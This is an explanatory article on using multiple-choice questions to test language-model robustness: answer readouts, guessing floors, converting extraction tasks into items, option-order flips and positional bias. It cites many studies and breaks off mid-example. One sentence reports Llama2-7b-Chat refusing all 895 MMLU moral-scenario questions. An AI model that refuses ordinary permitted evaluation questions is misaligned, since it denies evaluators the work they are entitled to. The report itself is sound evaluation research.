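# Multiple-choice questions as a robustness test for language models: option order, option wording and the choice of wrong answers

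## What is a multiple-choice question to a language model, and how is its answer read?

A multiple-choice question gives a problem and a short list of possible answers, one of which counts as correct. Schools and examination boards widely adopted the format in the mid-twentieth century, and it is now one of the most common ways to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Evaluators can also use it to check the results of other tests. For example, if a model has found a date in a long document, an evaluator can test how reliable that success was by offering the date as one option in a list. The evaluator can then reorder the options, reword them or replace some of the wrong ones, and see whether the model still chooses the same date.

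Test designers call a multiple-choice question an *item*. The *stem* is the question itself and any passage it refers to. The listed answers are the *options*. The *correct option* is the one scored as right, and the wrong ones are *distractors*. Each option usually has an *option label*, such as A, B, C or D. *K* is the number of options, most often four.

Multiple-choice questions appeal to evaluators because they are easy to mark. Free-text answers are harder because one idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem" of the field. Human graders can get round it, but they are slow and expensive. A fixed list of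 options avoids it because a program only has to compare two letters.

### Three readouts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It generates text by selecting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. This procedure does not itself choose among four options, so the evaluator needs a rule, called the *readout*, to turn the model's output into a chosen option.

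The rule that takes the least compute uses a single token. The evaluator shows the stem and the labelled options, ends the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable label counts as the model's choice, even if some other token was more probable than all four. Many studies, including *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), then rescale the label probabilities so that they sum to one. The rescaled values no longer show how much probability the labels had originally, which can be close to zero.

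Alternatively, the model writes a reply and a program finds the chosen option in it. The prompt may ask for only the letter, or for reasoning first (a "chain of thought") and the letter at the end. The same replies can yield different accuracies depending on the rules for finding the letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* takes the last explicit answer in the reasoning or, failing that, the last letter standing alone, and treats the item as unusable if there is neither. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, count a reply without a recoverable choice as an error.

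The oldest of the three readouts needs no labels and usually no list. The evaluator attaches each option's text to the stem in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(option | stem) = log P(token 1 | stem) + log P(token 2 | stem, token 1) + …

Researchers call this cloze scoring. Every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, which favours short options, so evaluators usually divide by length. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) divides by the number of tokens, while *Global PIQA* (2025) divides by bytes. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option's text has without the question, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just for being common. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) note in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* that K options take K runs of the model, or 2K with the second correction, while the label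 readout takes one. *OLMES* (2024) notes that cloze scoring cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above". The model scores each option without seeing the others, so "the above" refers to nothing, and normalisation doesn't fix this.

The example below, in which both the item and the numbers in the table are invented, shows how much the readouts can differ. The stem is: "The east wing of the museum closed in March for repairs to the roof. The west wing closed in May after a pipe burst. Why did the west wing close?"

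| Option | Probability of its letter as next token | Tokens in its text | Log-probability of its text | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Repairs to the roof | 0.31 | 4 | −7.2 | −1.8 |
| B. A burst pipe | 0.22 | 3 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| C. To save money on heating over the winter | 0.04 | 8 | −9.6 | −1.2 |
| D. Fire | 0.02 | 1 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The label readout picks A, because A has the highest probability of the four letters, 0.31. If the model writes freely, it also starts with the token "A", but as the article in "A burst pipe closed the west wing", which clearly matches option B. The text readout without normalisation picks D, whose text is one token long. When the score is divided by length, the text readout picks C, a long phrase in which each word makes the next easy to predict. Only the written answer is correct in this example, though different probabilities could have made another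 readout correct instead.

The article "A" at the start of a reply is sometimes misread as the label A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C" and calls the error first-token misinterpretation. It separates this from misalignment, in which the reply opens with something that is not a label, such as "I believe the answer is A".

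The way an answer is read can also make a large difference to measured accuracy. Li and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the 4,241 test questions of ScienceQA, a set of science questions, some with pictures. Reading the label probabilities gave 80.76% accuracy, reading answers written after reasoning gave 75.24%, and scoring the option text with length normalisation gave 52.32%. When they added "Let me think step by step." to the prompt but still read the label probabilities before the model had written any reasoning, accuracy fell to 45.48%. A small classifier trained on the model's internal state at that same point reached 78.94%, so the state still held information about the answer. The label was being read at a point where the prompt had asked for prose. They recommend reading the answer where the prompt asks for it.

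No readout is best for every model. Biderman and colleagues compared cloze scoring with lettered options on the harder part of ARC, a school science test. The older GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% with cloze scoring and 26.6% with letters, hardly better than guessing, while Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with cloze scoring and 81.3% with letters. A weak model may be unable to connect a letter to the text beside it, in which case the label readout measures that inability rather than knowledge of science. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, also find that the better format depends on scale, with cloze scoring suiting their models of two billion parameters and lettered options becoming competitive in larger ones. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the two formats across 22 models, treats the better format as dependent on the task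 too.

### From letter probabilities to written answers

Early language models did not follow instructions well and often didn't write a usable answer to a question, so evaluators had good reason to rank probabilities instead. They kept doing so even after developers began to tune models to follow instructions and converse. A tuned model may start its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer, and evaluators can't see either behavior by ranking the probabilities of four letters.

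In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the written answer in six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 9.0% for Mixtral. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement in most cases but did not remove it.

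In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether first-token or written answers are more stable when the question changes. They introduced typos, swapped letters or words in the stem, and shuffled the options. For each question they computed the entropy of the answers across the altered versions, which is zero when every version gets the same answer and rises as the answers vary more. Written answers were generally more stable. Under shuffled options, Llama2-7b-Chat had an entropy of 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written ones, compared with 0.63 and 0.40 under typos. The exception was Mistral-7b, whose two readouts disagreed on only 10.2% of questions and were about equally stable. The readouts also differed in accuracy, with Gemma-7b scoring 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer.

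So part of the fragility that earlier work reported came from how the answers were read. But a model can give stable results without being useful. Llama2-7b-Chat refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios category, so its written answers there showed no preference for any letter.

Evaluators now usually score chat and reasoning models on their written answers, partly because token probabilities are often unavailable. Mai and Liang (2024) explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that they moved Stanford's evaluation from token probabilities to generated letters because many commercial interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, don't return probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025) obtained probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and none from Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models it tested.

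The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses a typical current procedure. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the prompt requires a last line of the form "Answer: A", and a search pattern takes the last match in the reply, so a model that corrects itself gets credit for the correction. This kind of extraction has become fairly dependable. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using search patterns backed by a second model. Human annotators agreed with the extraction on 98.7% of the 1,280 items they reviewed.

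Multiple choice has become somewhat less prominent in evaluations of the strongest models. Artificial Analysis dropped two well-known multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, from its headline index during 2026. None of the nine tests now in the index is multiple choice, although the firm still runs several such tests separately. Researchers still read answers from probabilities when they study models whose weights are public. According to *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), the standard method for models without instruction tuning is still to score the text of each option by its length-normalised probability. Researchers who prefer letter probabilities can easily check them against what the model writes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reads the probabilities of the letters at the first step, then lets the model continue to see whether it writes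 the most probable one.

### The guessing floor

Whatever the readout, a respondent that picks at random gets 1/K of the items right on average, or 25% with four options. The usual correction for guessing puts that floor at zero and a perfect score at one:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 70% on four-option items into (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. This assumes that the model can answer 60% of the items and guesses at random on the other 40%, getting a quarter of those right. But models rarely guess completely at random. A model that can rule out two distractors has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, so the corrected score overstates the share of items it can answer.

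The floor also depends on how many options each question has. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a post on a leaderboard's discussion page, ekurtic observed that only 83% of MMLU-Pro questions have the advertised ten options and the rest have between three and nine, so a single floor of one in ten is too low. In ScienceQA, more than half of the questions have two options. Li and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks the first option would score 40.0% there if the options were shuffled. The 45% they recorded for the mismatched readout is only slightly above that floor, though it would be well above the 25% floor of a four-option test.

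### Changes that should not matter, and changes that should

A model is *robust* on an item if it gives the same answer when the item changes in ways that don't affect the right answer. In the museum item, an evaluator could list "A burst pipe" first, label the options 1 to 4, or ask "What was the reason for the west wing's closure?" without changing the right answer. If the model then chooses an option with different content, either its original choice depended on something other than the passage, or the new wording changed the meaning more than its writer thought. The reordering measures described later all require a fixed readout, because changing the readout can alter the answer by itself. A robust model can still be inaccurate, for example if it picks the wrong answer "Repairs to the roof" every time.

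Other edits change the task. The evaluator could replace "Fire" with "A frozen pipe", which a careless reader might accept, or delete "A burst pipe" so that no listed answer is right. A lower score with the harder distractor may mean only that the question is harder, and a model that gives the same answer after the deletion as before is making a mistake. Counting every changed answer as instability would mix up these cases. Work on evaluation metrics makes a similar distinction. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) cites a 2021 design that pairs changes a metric must detect with harmless changes that must not lower its score.

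Some edits fall in between. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues also added three options to each question: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". The right answer stayed the same, but the model could now avoid choosing any of the original four options. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models, first-token answers changed on up to nearly 70% of questions, while written answers changed much less. For Mistral-7b, both kinds of answer changed on about 25.5% of questions. Some of those changes are surely instability, but others may come from a model that had been guessing and now sensibly chooses "I don't know". The rate of change alone doesn't show how many changes are of each kind.

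## How is an extraction task turned into multiple-choice questions, and what does the change test?

Information extraction means finding particular facts in a text and recording them in a fixed form. The facts can be entities (people, companies, places), relations between entities (who works for whom) or values for form fields (a date of admission). The user usually supplies a schema, which lists the fields to fill and the kind of value each one takes. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) compares the schema to a coding sheet. Models sometimes fill a field with a value that the document doesn't support, and in a spreadsheet a wrong value looks no different from a right one. One way to check an extracted value is to ask for the same fact again as a multiple-choice question.

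### Building the question and its twin

An evaluator might want to test whether a model can extract Mara Lind's employer from this invented sentence: "After nine years at Halden Bank, Mara Lind joined Orrin Shipping as finance director in 2019."

1. Fix the field. "Employer" is too loose, because the sentence names two. The stem therefore asks: "According to the sentence, which organisation employed Mara Lind after her move?"
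2. Take the correct value, Orrin Shipping, from a human annotation or a check against the text. If the evaluator took it from the model's own earlier output, the item would only measure whether the model agrees with itself.
3. Collect candidates of the same type. The sentence itself supplies Halden Bank, a real employer at the wrong time. Other texts supply organisations such as Corran Foods. A year or a job title would be a poor distractor, since a model could rule it out without reading the sentence.
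4. Add a none-of-the-above option. "None of the other options" is the safer wording, because "none of the above" makes sense only at the end of the list.
5. Put the options in random order, record the order, and ask again in other orders.
6. Make a twin item without the correct value. Another outside organisation takes its place, so that the number of options stays the same.

| | Original item | Twin item |
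|---|---|---|
| A | Halden Bank | Halden Bank |
| B | Orrin Shipping | Tessel Airways |
| C | Corran Foods | Corran Foods |
| D | None of the other options | None of the other options |
| Correct | B | D |

Converted items need checking. The checklist in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) requires exactly one clearly correct option, no duplicates and no clues that give the answer away. Duplicates are easy to miss in extraction, where "Orrin" and "Orrin Shipping Ltd" may be the same company. An option taken from another text can also be true, for instance if Lind sits on the board of Corran Foods. The stem says "according to the sentence" to rule out such options.

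Reordering the original item should not change the chosen company, but the twin is a different task with a different right answer. If the model picks Orrin Shipping in the original and Halden Bank in the twin, it has made an invalid forced choice. Its correct answer on the original is then less convincing, because it may have just picked the best company on the list both times. The section on the none-of-the-above option covers how often models do this.

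Choosing "None of the other options" in the original item is a different mistake, since the model misses a value that is there. For ordinary extraction, *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for filling in complex forms, similarly separates omissions, which leave out a value that the document contains, from hallucinations, which supply one where the field should be empty. The sentence in the twin item still names Orrin Shipping, so the item doesn't quite test an empty field. To test that, the evaluator would also have to edit the text, perhaps to "Mara Lind left Halden Bank in 2019 after nine years."

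### Relations written out as sentences

The Mara Lind item fixes the relation and offers entities as options. An evaluator can also fix two entities and offer relations, as Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) did in *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, with a method they called QA4RE. They wanted to improve extraction, not test robustness. Instruction-tuned models did badly at relation extraction, and the researchers suspected that the models had seen too few examples in training. Such tasks made up less than 1% of the collections used for instruction tuning, while question answering made up 12–15% of the large ones, so turning relation extraction into question answering might help.

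The method turns each relation type into a sentence with two gaps. For example, the label "per:employee_of" becomes "[person] is the employee of [organisation]". For Mara Lind and Orrin Shipping, the options would include "Mara Lind is the employee of Orrin Shipping" and, for the case where no relation applies, "Mara Lind has no known relations to Orrin Shipping". A type constraint removes relations that cannot fit the two entities, such as one about headquarters, which a person does not have. The model must choose the option that can be inferred from the sentence and answer with its letter.

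The baseline was a plain prompt that also listed the possible relations but asked the model to write the relation's label. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing from a list, not multiple choice with fully free extraction.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 random examples from each of four datasets: TACRED, two corrected versions of it (TACREV and RETACRED), and SemEval 2010 Task 8, which covers relations between common nouns, such as cause and effect. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's stated relations that are right) and recall (the share of true relations that it finds):

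F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A "no relation" answer doesn't count as a relation found. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | Four-dataset average, plain | Four-dataset average, QA4RE | SemEval, plain | SemEval, QA4RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40.1 | 46.0 | 19.4 | 32.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 39.8 | 43.9 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 43.2 | 45.9 | 30.1 | 31.6 |
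| text-davinci-003 | 47.6 | 55.8 | 36.0 | 43.3 |
| FLAN-T5 XLarge | 46.6 | 54.3 | 32.4 | 42.5 |
| FLAN-T5 XXLarge | 46.5 | 55.1 | 29.2 | 44.1 |

Every model improved on average, and F1 rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the models outscored the best earlier method that needed no relation-extraction training, which averaged 50.1.

The option sentences alone do not explain the gain. Adding the same sentences to the plain prompt as explanations changed F1 on TACRED by +0.5, −3.9 and +1.7 points for the three davinci models, compared with +8.6, +3.1 and +11.3 with the full method. In another test, text-davinci-003 judged separately whether each option sentence followed from the text. Its average fell to 35.0, well below its result with the plain prompt. The paper attributes this to a badly placed cut-off and to the model never seeing the candidates side by side.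 This matters for anyone who uses multiple choice as a check, because a model that picks the right relation from a list may not recognise it in isolation.

The models' readiness to state a relation also changed, which F1 doesn't show. With QA4RE, FLAN-T5 XXLarge's recall on TACRED rose from 47.9% to 82.9%, but its precision fell from 52.1% to 40.6%. *Revisiting Large Language Models as Zero-shot Relation Extractors* (Li, Wang and Ke, 2023) reports that 78.56% of TACRED's test items have no relation, which leaves about 214 true relations per 1,000 items. At that rate, the model would have stated roughly 95 wrong relations per 1,000 items with the plain prompt and 260 with QA4RE. For text-davinci-003, precision and recall both rose, so a greater readiness to state relations doesn't fully explain the improvement.

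SemEval has no entity types, so the type constraint could not shorten the list of options, and every question had 19. The six main models still scored higher with QA4RE on this dataset, though two barely improved. Three smaller FLAN-T5 models, with 80 to 780 million parameters, lost between 2.2 and 8.9 points on SemEval but gained on the other three datasets. The authors suspect that these models had trouble with the long input. Text-davinci-001, an older model with weaker instruction tuning, averaged 14.9 with QA4RE and 22.3 without it. When models like these choose a wrong answer, they may be struggling more with the list of options than with the sentence.

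### Does the conversion still help newer models?

Rahimi, Dumitru and Surdeanu (2025), in *Relation-Aware Prompting Makes Large Language Models Effective Zero-shot Relation Extractors*, reran QA4RE on the same four datasets with GPT-4.1. Its advantage almost disappeared, with QA4RE averaging 56.4 and the plain prompt 55.9. Even that half-point lead depends on the plain prompt's reported TACRED score of 37.9, but the precision and recall printed with it imply about 42. On SemEval, which has 19 options, QA4RE scored 43.8 and the plain prompt 60.0.

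Their own method keeps the multiple-choice question but first shortens the list of relations. Where entity types are unavailable, the model reads the relation definitions and annotation guidelines and narrows the relations to three. The prompt then adds a none-of-the-above option and asks for the best choice. It also includes invented examples and, except on SemEval, a summary of how the two entities are related. With this method GPT-4.1 averaged 72.9 and reached 82.1 on SemEval. In a separate test on TACRED, leaving out the shortening step cut the F1 of GPT-4o mini from 61.9 to 45.1. The set of candidates can therefore matter more than whether the model answers with a letter or a label. However, if the model drops the right relation while shortening the list, it can't choose it later.

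The task is still not trivial for more recent models. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a minimal prompt without examples and measured average F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.66 on general-domain datasets. A model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on such data, reached 0.83. They attribute the difference to the small model's adaptation to the task rather than to greater ability. A relation-extraction score therefore partly measures familiarity with a dataset's labels and conventions. In another condition they listed the allowed labels in the prompt, and they note that such a list alone does not stop a model from writing something else.

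Designers also disagree on whether to let the model decline to answer. The extraction prompt in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) lists the permitted relations, forbids "no relation", "none" and "unknown", and tells the model to pick the closest relation. That rule may suit a dataset in which every pair has a relation. It would be useless in a robustness check that uses the twin item, where picking the closest candidate is the error the evaluator wants to detect.

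### Revising an extracted entity

Extraction systems can also use multiple choice to correct their own output. In *Entity Quality Enhancement in Knowledge Graphs through LLM-based Question Answering*, Kamaladdini Ezzabady and Benamara (2025) first had a model extract triples (two entities and the relation between them) from scientific abstracts. Many entities were ordinary noun phrases with unclear boundaries, so the model might return "100,000 words" where the annotators had marked "words". A parser then collected overlapping noun phrases from the same sentence, and the model chose the better entity from these candidates or "None of the above". They shuffled the options and averaged over the orders to reduce the effect of position.

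After revision, GPT-4 had both entities exactly right in 609 of 1,384 matched triples on one dataset, up from 454, and in 1,142 of 2,309 on the other, up from 935. Mistral 7B also improved by this measure. Llama 3.1 8B got worse on both datasets, dropping from 171 to 137 of 310 and from 435 to 381 of 957, so the multiple-choice step made more of its correct triples wrong than it fixed. GPT-4's gain could come from the format or from the four worked examples of common errors, which were only in the multiple-choice prompt.

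The candidates here are versions of one phrase, so choosing among them tests whether a model can identify where a name begins and ends. Choosing between Halden Bank and Orrin Shipping, which are different companies, also counts as choosing an entity, but it tests whether the model can identify who employed whom. *ANCHOR* (2026), in its overview of extraction from reports of events, describes a third use, in which a model reasons about the event before picking each participant from several candidates.

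### Swapping the order while the evidence shrinks

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) measured what happens when only the order of the options changes, which none of the projects above set out to do. It used SQuAD-it, an Italian reading-comprehension dataset in which the passage always contains the answer. Gemini 2 wrote a plausible wrong answer for each of the 7,609 test questions, turning each one into a choice between two options. Five models answered every question twice, once in each order.

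The models then answered three versions of the questions, with less evidence each time. In the first, they had the passage, the question and two answers. In the second, they had only the question and the same two answers. In the third, they had the question and two answers unrelated to it, both wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the target answer when it was listed first and when it was listed second. In the last column, the target is one of the two wrong answers.

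| Model | Passage given | No passage | No passage, neither answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0 / 84.6 | 66.2 / 28.8 | 64.8 / 10.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.8 / 90.7 | 69.5 / 66.2 | 41.1 / 59.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0 / 90.9 | 76.5 / 61.2 | 61.6 / 26.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0 / 91.3 | 69.3 / 76.2 | 25.6 / 52.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.3 / 91.2 | 63.7 / 76.1 | 70.5 / 28.8 |

When the models were given the passage, four of the five had scores that differed by about two points or less between the two answer orders. Llama scored more than nine points lower when the correct answer came second. Without the passage, the gaps mostly widened. Llama and Gemini 1.5 did better with the correct answer first, while Gemini 2 and Phi-4 did better with it second. When neither answer was right, all five clearly favored one position. The section on letters and positions covers why uncertainty has this effect.

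The first column is the relevant one for extraction, and its results are fairly reassuring. Removing the passage turns a reading task into a test of memory, and removing the correct answer changes the task again. Only swapping the options within a column keeps the correct answer the same. Labruna and colleagues write that the bias grows exponentially with uncertainty, but three conditions that differ in kind are too few to establish that pattern. They also measured how often the choice stayed the same, because accuracy can be similar in both orders when changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right.

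The last column also needs care because the prompt told the models to pick the more plausible answer even if they thought neither was correct, so their choices were not invalid forced choices in the sense used here. Many replies still broke the required format. Gemini 2 gave about 1,700 unusable replies in each order, and the authors observed that models often implicitly rejected both answers. They suggest adding an option such as "neither response is valid" in future tests.

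### When the list itself causes the disagreement

A schema with a fixed set of permitted values works like a multiple-choice question with the same options for every document. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, used such a schema on hospital discharge summaries. It had 17 fields with the options yes, no and not documented, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury, and 47 tags for the main reason for admission. "No" meant that the note explicitly ruled out the finding, and "not documented" meant that the note did not mention it. Murin wrote three prompts for the same schema: one in continuous prose, one that required supporting quotes first, and one in the form of a questionnaire. Murin ran all three on the same 1,500 notes with two models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, with random sampling switched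 off.

To compare the prompts, Murin used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for the amount that chance would produce and has the same form as the correction for guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The median kappa between prompts was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Nearly all the disagreement was about how to answer when a note didn't mention the finding. In a larger pool of 6,500 notes run on the small model, 69% of disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" after the fact, the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91. Merging categories always removes some disagreement, but here it removed most of it, and the larger model was now clearly more consistent. The prompts mostly agreed on whether a finding was present, and much of the apparent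 instability came from the fine distinction between "no" and "not documented".

The results for the main admission reason were different. Changing the prompt changed the chosen tag on about one note in eight with GPT-5.4, the larger model, and on roughly 26% to 32% of notes with GPT-5.4-nano. Switching between the two models under the same prompt changed the tag on nearly half of the notes. Much of the disagreement involved catch-all tags such as "other", which made up 44% of the small model's tag assignments and 26% of the large model's.

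Murin had no human annotations to check the answers against, so these figures measure stability, not accuracy. An automated procedure had also rewritten the questionnaire prompt to bring it closer to the other two, which probably makes the three prompts look more alike than independently written ones would. The study covers only two models, both from one developer, and one hospital database. Even so, an evaluator who finds that answers change between prompts should check which options they switch between before attributing the change to how the model reads the text, and should test again when the model changes.

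### Comparing free extraction with choice

Models can give conflicting answers when producing an answer and when judging one, which *RankAlign* (2025) calls the generator–validator gap. For an extraction check, it is useful to compare the two answers item by item. Each item has one of four outcomes.

| Free extraction | Multiple choice | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model can both find the value and pick it out. The evidence is better if the choice survives reordering and the model declines in the twin item. |
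| Right | Wrong | The list caused trouble through its order, its length or an attractive distractor, or the item has a second defensible answer. |
| Wrong | Right | The model recognises a value it did not produce, or it ruled out the distractors, or it guessed. The scorer may also have rejected a free answer that was right in substance. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model probably cannot find the value. If it gives the same "wrong" value both times, the answer key deserves a second look. |

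Average scores hide most of this, because the difference between the two accuracies depends only on the items where exactly one format succeeds:

choice accuracy − free accuracy = share right only by choice − share right only by free extraction

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored about 15 percentage points higher on news questions with five options than on the same questions without options. This gap could mean that the options helped on 15% of questions and never hurt, or that they helped on 25% and hurt on 10%.

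Differences in marking can also move items from one outcome to another. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,080 questions about long audio recordings, once with four options and once as open questions. Without the options, a model can't reach the answer by elimination. But the marking changes too. A multiple-choice answer needs only the right letter, while language-model judges score the open answers against a detailed rubric that gives partial credit. To sort these results into the four outcomes, an evaluator must first decide how high a rubric score counts as right. A strict threshold would put more items in the row where only the multiple-choice answer was right, even if the model understood the recording equally well in both formats.

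The list also gives the model information about the answer. In the Mara Lind item, the options show that the answer is an organisation and how to write its name. A model that freely extracts "Orrin" may fail an exact-match test and then pass the multiple-choice version by choosing "Orrin Shipping", even though it interpreted the sentence the same way both times. Evaluators can reduce this problem by specifying the type and form of the answer in the free-extraction prompt too, and by accepting reasonable variants.

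Missing candidates cause the opposite problem. In the entity-revision study by Kamaladdini Ezzabady and Benamara, the parser left the correct entity off the list in 21% of cases, so no model could have selected the annotated entity in more than 79% of all cases. GPT-4 chose correctly in 81% to 87% of the cases where the correct entity was listed. Earlier filtering can impose a similar limit. *Enhancing Software-Related Information Extraction via Single-Choice Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Otto, Upadhyaya and Dietze, 2024) used a small model to select the sentences that might mention software. It found only 88.2% of them, so the language model never saw the rest. In a robustness test, the evaluator normally puts the correct value on the list by hand, so the score overestimates how well a system would do if it had to find its own candidates.

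Sometimes a question has more than one correct answer. Otto and colleagues also turned possible relations into claims such as "8 is the version of SPSS" and asked the model to choose among them. The model often erred because more than one relation could plausibly link the same pair, which was a main source of error. Li, Wang and Ke raise the same problem with QA4RE, which allows only one relation per pair. If the stem about Mara Lind had asked where she has worked, Halden Bank and Orrin Shipping would both be correct, and a model that switched between them when the option order changed would not be making a mistake.

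The evaluator can narrow the stem, as the words "after her move" do, or split the question. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, tried splitting. A question with three correct and six incorrect options became three questions, each with one correct option and the same six incorrect ones. Performance rose by 12.53%. *SATA-BENCH* concludes that models can often identify individual correct answers without knowing how many there are. Split questions don't test whether a model knows that number, so it can pass all of them and still return an incomplete list when it has to extract the answers without options.

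## How much do answers change when the options are reordered?

When an evaluator reorders the options, many of a model's answers may change while its score stays almost the same, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones and a switch between two wrong options doesn't affect the score. To measure order sensitivity, evaluators therefore ask each question with the options in several orders and record which option the model chooses each time.

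### Counting flips

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways and ten options in more than 3.6 million, so evaluators rarely try them all. A common shortcut is to rotate the list. K options have K rotations, known as the cyclic orderings, which together put every option in every position once. The table shows the four cyclic orderings of the museum item, with the options shortened, and the answers of two invented models.

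| Ordering | A | B | C | D | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roof | Pipe | Heating | Fire | B (Pipe) | A (Roof) |
| 2 | Fire | Roof | Pipe | Heating | C (Pipe) | A (Fire) |
| 3 | Heating | Fire | Roof | Pipe | D (Pipe) | A (Heating) |
| 4 | Pipe | Heating | Fire | Roof | A (Pipe) | A (Pipe) |

The first model chooses the burst pipe in every ordering, so its letter changes. The second model always answers A and therefore gives four different reasons for the closure. Only the second model flips, because a flip is a change in the chosen content. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content differs between orderings. An evaluator can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

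Park and Lee report a case in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* involving a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The published order lists "heat" at A, and Phi-3-mini, a small open model, correctly answered A. It also answered A in the other three rotations, when A stood for electrical, solar and light. "Heat" still had between 0.32 and 0.44 of the probability in those orders, but the option at A had more. A test that used only the published order would have marked the model correct, even though it chooses "heat" only when that option comes first.

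Accuracy limits how many questions can flip. Only one option is correct, so a question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer. With K orderings per question, this gives

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the average over all K orderings. A model that averages 98% on four-option questions can flip on at most 8% of them. At 75% and below, the limit reaches 100% and no longer restricts anything. The flip rate also limits how far the score can move. Only flipping questions can change from right to wrong or back, so a model with a flip rate of 10% cannot have scores more than ten points apart in any two of the orderings.

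Testing only the cyclic orderings understates how many answers could change. Ok, Park and Lee ran eight open models through all 24 orders on four benchmarks and found an average flip rate of 47.2%, compared with 37.7% for the cyclic orderings alone. The combinations of model and benchmark ranked almost identically on both measures, so the cyclic flip rate is good enough for comparing models.

A question is unstable if the model's answer changes with the order of the options, and a single reshuffle misses more unstable questions when there are more options. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested Laya, a small model that scores the listed options directly instead of writing a reply. Two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve. Four orders exposed 92% of the unstable five-option questions and 82% of the twelve-option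 ones. The twelve-option percentages are probably too high, because Khan and L could only count a question as unstable if its answer changed within the six orders they tried, out of about 479 million possible orders.

### What uneven letter counts can and cannot show

Another way to look for an order effect is to count letters. Suppose an evaluator asks every question in all K cyclic orderings and pools the answers. A model that ignored order would choose each letter exactly 1/K of the time, even if it often chose the wrong content, because each option spends equal time at each letter. The pooled spread measures the departure from that even split. It is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers:

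pooled spread = √[ (1/K) × sum over letters of (share of answers − 1/K)² ]

Ok, Park and Lee proved that the pooled spread is the product of two quantities. The proof takes a few lines:

1. A question that doesn't flip puts one answer on each letter, as the first model's museum answers do. Its share for every letter is exactly 1/K.
2. The flipping questions can have uneven shares. Call their combined share for a letter *g*.
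3. If *F* is the flip rate, the share of all answers on that letter is (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g.
4. Subtracting 1/K leaves F × (g − 1/K). Every departure from an even split is therefore F times the departure among the flipping questions alone.
5. Multiplying all the departures by F also multiplies their standard deviation by F.

The standard deviation of the shares among flipping questions is called the positional skew, so

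pooled spread = flip rate × positional skew

For example, suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each in four different orders, giving 400 answers. On 20 of the questions, the option it chooses changes with the order. Of the 80 answers to those questions, 40% are A and 20% each are B, C and D.

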